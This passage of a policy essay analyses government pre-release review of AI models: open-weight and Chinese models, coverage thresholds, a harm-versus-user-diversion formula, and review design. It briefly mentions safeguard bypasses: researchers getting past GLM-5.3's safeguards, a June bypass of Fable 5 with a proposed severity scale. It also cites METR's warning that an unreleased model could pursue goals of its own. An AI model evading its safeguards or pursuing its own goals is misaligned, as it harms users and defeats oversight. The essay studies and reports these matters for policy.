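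A rule for hosts may also be easier to defend in court than a rule against publishing. Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. Khawam (2026) similarly concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

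Truth on the Market opposes export controls but says companies that provide access to models are often well placed to prevent misuse. In 2025 the administration discussed regulating such providers through an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, according to Axios.

### Why Chinese laboratories can ignore the scheme

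American developers take part in the voluntary review because the government can hurt them if they refuse, but it can do much less to a Chinese laboratory. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist, when it released GLM-5.3, so the government had used one of its main threats.

MacCarthy would require every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to pass a review before entering the American market. This would also give the United States leverage in its AI safety talks with China, which were due to begin in September. But a developer that gives its weights away may have little American revenue to lose. Airbnb, for example, runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States for an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, according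 to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

The threat of exclusion gives much less leverage over Moonshot than over OpenAI. Leverage over Chinese developers may grow, because some of their new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. These developers also sell access to models on their own servers and presumably value their reputation among American programmers.

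Chinese law could be another obstacle to reviewing Chinese models. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce and leading technology companies discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models, including open and unreleased ones, according to Reuters reporting cited in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026). Leaking such technology could become a national security offence. If Beijing adopted such rules, a Chinese company might break the law by giving an unreleased model to American testers.

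The American government could download the weights and test them itself without needing cooperation, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. It could then stop American hosts from offering the model until it passed. That review would come before commercial use in the United States but after release, so attackers could have the model throughout.

### What Washington and Beijing have done since July

According to Zhou, by mid-October the US government had not banned Chinese open models from commercial use or blacklisted their developers over alleged distillation. It has mostly restricted its own use of the models. On 19 October, the chairman of the House China committee welcomed a Department of Homeland Security order banning DeepSeek from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies (Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026)).

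Several proposals go further. In July Senator Cotton, a Republican, urged the Commerce Department to support a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models (Cotton, 2026). The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying models from "foreign entities of concern" or software built on those models. The Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese developers. It would also cover "derivative models", so a supplier could not lightly retrain a Qwen model and sell it to the department under a new name. Zhou notes that such rules could discourage use of Chinese models well beyond the government, because contractors may not want to maintain two versions of their software.

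In September, Congress also advanced a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department tightened controls in November on AI chips for third-party data centres abroad. Fewer chips could slow foreign developers and so lengthen their capability lag, but would not make any model safer.

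None of these measures would test an open model before release. The House committees' recommendation that the government systematically evaluate Chinese models probably comes closest.

China has moved towards controlling the weights themselves. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would apply when models containing restricted technology are deployed abroad, but not to API access, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Six days later, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The October announcements are consistent with Webster's argument in August that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them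 (*Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, 2026).

The American framework provides for review of closed models but not published weights, while the Chinese proposal would control the export of weights but not online access. If Beijing refused to allow a leading model's weights abroad, American users could lose their most capable exempt systems without any action by Washington. Some might then use the same model on its developer's servers in China, which would expose more of their data but let the developer monitor misuse.

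### Where else to draw the line

A regulator has to exempt some models because it could not examine every student project. The table applies four possible rules to five invented models. The first rule is assumed to cover only closed models.

| Invented model | Distribution form | Training compute | Measured hacking ability | Number of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New flagship of a popular closed chatbot | Reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed | Reviewed |
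| Large, capable open-weight model that companies run privately | Exempt | Reviewed | Reviewed | Exempt |
| Small open-weight model, distilled from a larger one and good at hacking | Exempt | Exempt | Reviewed | Exempt |
| Closed hacking tool with 500 customers, adapted from a small model | Reviewed | Exempt | Reviewed | Exempt |
| Small, weak closed chatbot with 50 million users | Reviewed | Exempt | Exempt | Reviewed |

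A rule that exempts models with open weights would exempt even the most capable ones. Programmers who want a new model quickly would move to these models, as would attackers who want no safeguards, and developers could publish weights to avoid review. Reviewing every open model, however, would include a lot of harmless work. Among the ten most downloaded open text models in 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others, according to Özcan and colleagues.

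A compute threshold is easier to apply before release, because a developer knows roughly how much computing it has used. It exempts small models, including those distilled from larger ones unless the rule also counts the computing used for the larger model. Companies that want a cheap model would move to these small models, and so would criminals who want one they can run on their own machines. Developers could also stop training just below the limit.

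A threshold based on user numbers suits harms that grow with the audience, such as bad medical advice. But it would exempt specialist tools and private copies, which a careful attacker would use. A new model also has no users before release, so officials would have to guess the number from the developer's existing customers. They could hardly count an open model's users, since Alibaba may not know how many people use Qwen through companies like Airbnb.

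A review threshold based on measured capability would track danger most closely. Models below it would be exempt, so companies with easy tasks would move to them, while attackers would have to accept a weaker model. This limits the harm from displacement, but only for the abilities that officials measure. If they tested only for hacking, a model with dangerous knowledge of biology could remain exempt, and a would-be poisoner might choose it for that reason. Someone also has to test a model to find out whether it needs review, and for a foreign open model that may be possible only after publication.

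The current American framework applies a capability test but exempts open models, so dropping the exemption would leave a rule based on capability. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar rule, under which the evidence of a model's safety determines how openly its developer may release it.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Supporters of wider review would have to show that testing changes what developers publish. They could list open models that developers delayed, altered or withheld because of a test, and describe what those models could do without safeguards. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3's weights is some evidence, but Anthropic's researchers still got past the finished model's safeguards with simple techniques. Supporters would also need evidence that restrictions on hosts affect people who would misuse a model, perhaps by comparing criminal forums before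 and after a popular host removed a model.

Opponents of review would have to show either that an open model gives attackers almost nothing they don't already have, or that review would push enough people to less safe models. Lost sales for American developers would not be enough to show the second, because their customers might have moved to equally safe models.

The ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies gives researchers a first chance to observe such moves. They could check whether staff who used DeepSeek before October switched to an approved closed model, another Chinese model that the order does not name, or DeepSeek on their own phones. If the Senate's defence bill becomes law, researchers could also compare military contractors with similar companies that do no government work.

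## How a review can be designed to lose fewer users

After choosing which models to review, a government must decide how deeply to test them and how long to delay their release. Deeper tests usually make the reviewed model safer, but they can take longer and drive more users away. A good design keeps the tests that find serious faults while losing fewer users.

### A thorough review and a light one

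Take the earlier illustrative values, with harm per use of 10 for the unreviewed model (h0) and 16 for exempt systems (he). A thorough review lowers the model's harm per use (h1) to 4 but diverts 40% of its would-be use. A lighter review lowers h1 only to 7 but diverts 10%. Average harm is h1 + d × (he − h1), so:

- thorough review: 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 8.8
- light review: 7 + 0.1 × 9 = 7.9

Both reviews are better than no review, and the light one is better than the thorough one even though it removes only half as much harm from the model itself. But if the thorough review diverted 20% of users instead of 40%, average harm would fall to 6.4, making it clearly the better choice. Average harm is the same under both reviews when the thorough one diverts 32.5%.

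The ranking also depends on how harmful the exempt systems are. If their harm (h_e) were 10, the thorough review would still result in less harm than the lighter one, 6.4 compared with 7.3, even with 40% diversion. Officials who worry about losing users should therefore find out what those users would switch to before cutting tests.

With diversion still at 40%, the thorough review would also match the light review if hₑ fell from 16 to 13, or if its h₁ fell from 4 to 2.5. Most of the measures below reduce d, but a few change the other terms.

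### A deadline and what happens when it passes

A deadline reduces d by giving customers a date to plan around. The June order allows the government up to 30 days, less than some in the industry had expected, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. But that period ends when the model is released to trusted partners. A more useful rule would set a deadline for public release and specify what happens if testers haven't finished by then.

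If the default is to release models when the deadline passes, some will go out without a full review. If testers finish nine reviews in ten on time and the tenth model launches with its original harm of 10, the average h1 rises from 4 to 4.6. The deadline is still worthwhile if it cuts diversion from 40% to below about 37%. If the default is to keep holding the model, h1 stays at 4, but the wait becomes open-ended for the models that are hardest to judge. A compromise would be to release the model on the deadline with its riskiest functions blocked. Whatever the default, the review period should start only when testers have everything they need. Otherwise, a developer could use up the time by handing over information slowly.

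Deadlines can also make reviewers rush. Congress set review deadlines for new drugs in 1992, and *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that the FDA's decisions piled up just before those deadlines. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were two to three times more likely to leave the market later because of safety concerns. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) acknowledges that other researchers have since questioned how robust that finding is.

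Cohen and colleagues found a similar rush where no formal deadline applied. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, regulators approved 18.6% of drugs in December, more than double the average for other months. In the American and European data, drugs approved just before such informal deadlines had more reported adverse effects, even after adjusting for disease, market size and priority status. The study could not measure how much patients gained from getting drugs sooner, so it does not show that the rush did more harm than good. It does suggest that abolishing a formal deadline would not stop reviewers from rushing.

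Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank", in which regulators re-examine some drugs approved in busy periods before giving final clearance. For a closed AI model, testers could do the second check after launch, because the developer can still fix the model for everyone. That would catch some of the faults missed in a rush without making users wait.

### Testing while the developer is still preparing

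Because a review delays the launch only if it outlasts the developer's own preparations, starting it earlier reduces d without removing any tests.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that with three weeks or less, outside testers can usually find only obvious weaknesses. They can run public benchmarks and try basic ways around the safeguards, but they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A longer review gives them time for both, but the developer may change the model in the meantime and launch a version that differs from the one tested. Testers could therefore do most of the work on an early version and then spend a few days checking the final one.

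Deeper access can also let testers learn more in the same few weeks. For example, they can estimate how often a model would give a dangerous answer more accurately if they see the probability it assigns to each possible next word than if they only sample its replies. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving testers more access the more a model has improved. Testers might only send queries to a minor update, but could retrain a much more capable model and examine some of its internal workings. For a step change in capability, they could get full access to the model's internals. A regulator could set the length of a review in the same way, so that a developer releasing models every few weeks would not have to wait a month for each small update.

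Deeper access increases the risk that someone steals the model or its design, and early testing takes up the developer's staff time. Anthropic has promised to assign technical staff to work with government testers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would station independent examiners inside AI companies, as the government does at large banks and nuclear plants. Examiners who already know a model could test it faster at launch, though they might grow too sympathetic to the company.

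### Published criteria and early access

A developer that knows the pass mark can fix its model before submitting it, which lowers h1 and avoids repeated rounds of testing. Publishing the pass mark also helps customers judge how likely officials are to block the model. In June the Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for release. More than 25 organisations from the left and right later asked the White House to publish the framework it had finished in August, according to Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. They argued that secrecy favours the largest laboratories because officials had left most smaller and open-source developers out of the August briefings.

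The main drawback of publishing criteria is that developers may train their models to pass the test without making them safer. Regulators can limit this by publishing the levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires, while keeping the test questions secret.

It would also help if the body that sets the standard were not the only one judging models against it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency has both roles under the June order. It recommends adding federally funded research centres as independent assessors, but concedes that this would take more time. The extra check might lower h1 by catching errors, but it would raise d if it delayed the launch.

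Early access for vetted users reduces diversion (d) most if it goes to those who would otherwise leave soonest. Suppose security teams account for a fifth of a model's would-be use and would move 80% of it to exempt systems during a review, while everyone else would move 30%. Overall diversion would be 40%. If officials gave the security teams early access and those teams moved none of their use, diversion would drop to 24%. But if everyone else became more impatient as a result and moved 40% of their use, diversion would be 32%.

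Vetted users who get a model while testing continues also take on more risk, because testers may not yet have found its worst faults. Officials can also abuse the power to choose who gets early access. The Center for American Progress warns that an administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access before an election and deny it to the Democratic one. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, the government's standards institute, publish criteria for access based on what an organisation does. No usage figures show whether the organisations that regained Mythos 5 after the government's approval on 26 June were less likely to switch than those still waiting.

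### A previous model to fall back on

Since a good fallback reduces d, a regulator could ask developers to keep a model available for at least, say, three months after its successor launches. This would take up computing capacity, and users would be exposed to any faults in the old model for longer.

Hua's study suggests that most programmers would lose little by waiting for a new model. Besides the Fable 5 suspension, it examined five ordinary upgrades of Anthropic's models in 2026, following 1,208 developers for a week before and after they switched. The share of their pull requests merged within seven days changed by −0.9 percentage points (95% interval −1.9 to +0.2). Across a set of six upgrades, the new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but developers who switched had only 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who did not (interval −4.9% to +10.2%).

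As with the suspension, the merge rate had little room to rise, and people doing harder work might lose more by waiting. Customers may also leave because of a rival's higher benchmark scores, even if switching would not improve their own work. A regulator could discourage some of these departures by publishing how well the previous model handles common tasks.

### Repairing a fault without withdrawing the model

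Regulators can also drive users away after launch by withdrawing a whole model over a fault in one part of it. If the government had asked in June for a classifier to block risky requests, like the one Anthropic later added, most customers could have kept using Fable 5 for other work. But the government's order restricted access by nationality, so a classifier would not have satisfied it.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. It asks:

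- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score low on the first question, because weaker models could do the same things. A company has an interest in scoring its own faults leniently, so government testers should make their own assessment. They could then match the response to the severity. For a minor bypass, the developer could repair the model while people kept using it. For a more harmful but narrow one, it could temporarily send all requests of the affected kind to an older model. Officials would suspend the new model only if the bypass allowed a wide range of attacks.

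This reduces d, especially the part caused by fear of losing access, but some harm may continue until the repair is ready. A clumsy repair can also drive people away by blocking harmless work, as Fable 5's new classifier did. The Center for American Progress argues that Congress should make any government power to restrict a model temporary and subject to disclosure and court review. Customers would have less reason to fear an indefinite restriction.

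### Testing exempt models and favouring tested ones

Quick public tests of exempt models reduce the average harm from those models (he) if the results lead users to choose safer ones or hosting companies to add missing protections. Cutting he from 16 to 13 would lower average harm under the thorough review from 8.8 to 7.6, the same reduction as cutting diversion from 40% to 30%. Fast testing is possible, since the British and American governments published results for Kimi K3 within a week of its launch.

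Testers might save more time by predicting some of the results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimates a new model's benchmark scores from a few of its known scores and the scores of older models. For the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1, the median error was about 23% with one known score, 12% with five and 5% with ten. A government could run ten tests in the first few days, publish provisional estimates and spend the following weeks investigating any worrying results. But a method that predicts benchmark scores may not work for safeguards. It could also miss a model that is unusually good at hacking, the kind officials most need to find.

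Good results could also raise d by attracting people to an exempt model, but this is less of a problem because those users would be moving to one of the safer exempt models.

Governments can also favour tested models when they buy AI. The law firm Steptoe suggests in *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* that developers who take part in the American review may benefit from faster government procurement or less scrutiny from regulators. Faster procurement would give agencies a reason to wait for a reviewed model, which lowers d, but it would have little effect on private companies and none on criminals. Less scrutiny is riskier, since a model that has passed a hacking test may still mishandle personal data. A purchasing preference could shut out small developers unless officials let any company request a test, including companies that publish their models' weights.

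### What critics and supporters of approval propose

Before the June order, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposed mandatory approval. Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* argues that approving a model's release would become a political decision and that delays would discourage experiments. It adds that determined attackers would lose little, because foreign open-weight models would still be available online. Castro would rather see more money for CAISI's voluntary testing and repairs to the insecure software that attackers already exploit.

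This would answer the displacement objection by removing most of the delay. Better software security would also reduce the harm from every model, including exempt ones. But developers could ignore a bad test result, so h1 might stay close to h0. Castro's example of a slow regulator is extreme. The US aviation authority takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while the restriction on GPT-5.6 delayed its public release by 13 days. The warning about politics is stronger, given how the administration handled Fable 5.

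The James Madison Institute, another critic of approval, supports a proposal for laboratories to give CAISI access to models with important new capabilities a few weeks before release. That would need no new law. It is close to the text of the June order, so the disagreement is mainly over what officials may do if they dislike the results.

In January 2025, the independent evaluator METR criticised release-based testing for a different reason. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that before a powerful model is released, someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue goals of its own. The break-even formula leaves out these harms because it counts only use after release. A long review may even make them worse by keeping a dangerous model inside the company for longer.

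METR still considers testing before release probably necessary, but wants developers to test for dangerous abilities earlier, before staff use a model widely. It also calls for better security, internal monitoring and more openness about unreleased models. Earlier testing would also help keep users from moving to exempt systems, because testers would have less left to do at launch, although METR does not make that argument.

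*Certified Safe* (2024), an earlier paper, made the fullest case for formal approval. It proposed that developers should get permission before training any model above a large computing threshold. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of safety requirements and a test for each. The developer would run the tests after training, and the regulator would allow release only if the model met every requirement. The developer would also have continuing duties after launch.

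*Certified Safe* cites the same aviation authority as a success because only two people had died in American commercial aviation since 2010. It also describes how American drug approval began after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in 1937. The following year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety, but gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug. Congress extended the limit to 180 days in 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects.

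The proposal would try to limit displacement by exempting fewer systems. An American company would need approval even if it published its model's weights, and agreeing on the tests during training would shorten the wait for approval afterward. The proposal lists regulatory overhead and release without permission among its main difficulties. Foreign models would also remain a problem, since companies could still download unapproved ones.

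### What to measure and when to change course

Before launch, a regulator needs to estimate how much harm the review removes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that could help. A developer takes real conversations with a recent model, removes identifying details, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. A regulator could ask for this count when testing begins and again after the developer makes repairs. The difference would be a rough estimate of h0 − h1 for everyday use. Ordinary conversations contain few serious attacks, so testers would also need separate misuse tests. They should run the same tests on the most popular exempt models to estimate he.

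The regulator should also record how much each group of customers already uses exempt systems, so that it can later distinguish displacement from the existing trend. It should measure use again during the review, at launch and about three months later, to identify users who never return. Public labels like those in Hua's study are an easy place to start but miss most use. More precise measurement would require confidential data on individual accounts from developers and gateways. Because rival launches constantly affect the figures, the regulator should combine data from several reviews before drawing conclusions.

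After launch, the developer can count misbehaviour in real conversations and compare it with the forecast. The regulator should decide in advance which results would lead it to change the review:

| Result | Change to the review |
|---|---|
| Diversion exceeds half the break-even | Start testing earlier, shorten the wait or widen early access |
| Diversion exceeds the break-even | Stop delaying launches and test after release until the design is fixed |
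| Several reviews in a row remove almost no harm | Change the tests, or exempt that kind of model |
| Misbehaviour after launch is well above the forecast | Test more deeply before considering a shorter review |

The thorough review's values give a break-even of 50%, so the first change would come at 25% diversion, when average harm is 7. A regulator should calculate separate figures for companies and security teams. Usage data will not reveal criminals who switch, but researchers could watch underground forums to see whether members discuss exempt models more during a review.

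Testers should also record the day on which they find each serious fault. Suppose a fourth week of testing lowers h1 from 4.5 to 4 but raises diversion from 20% to 30%. Average harm would then rise from 6.8 to 7.6, so the regulator should end the review after three weeks. If the fourth week instead lowered h1 from 7 to 4, average harm would fall from 8.8 to 7.6, and the extra week would be justified despite the lost users.
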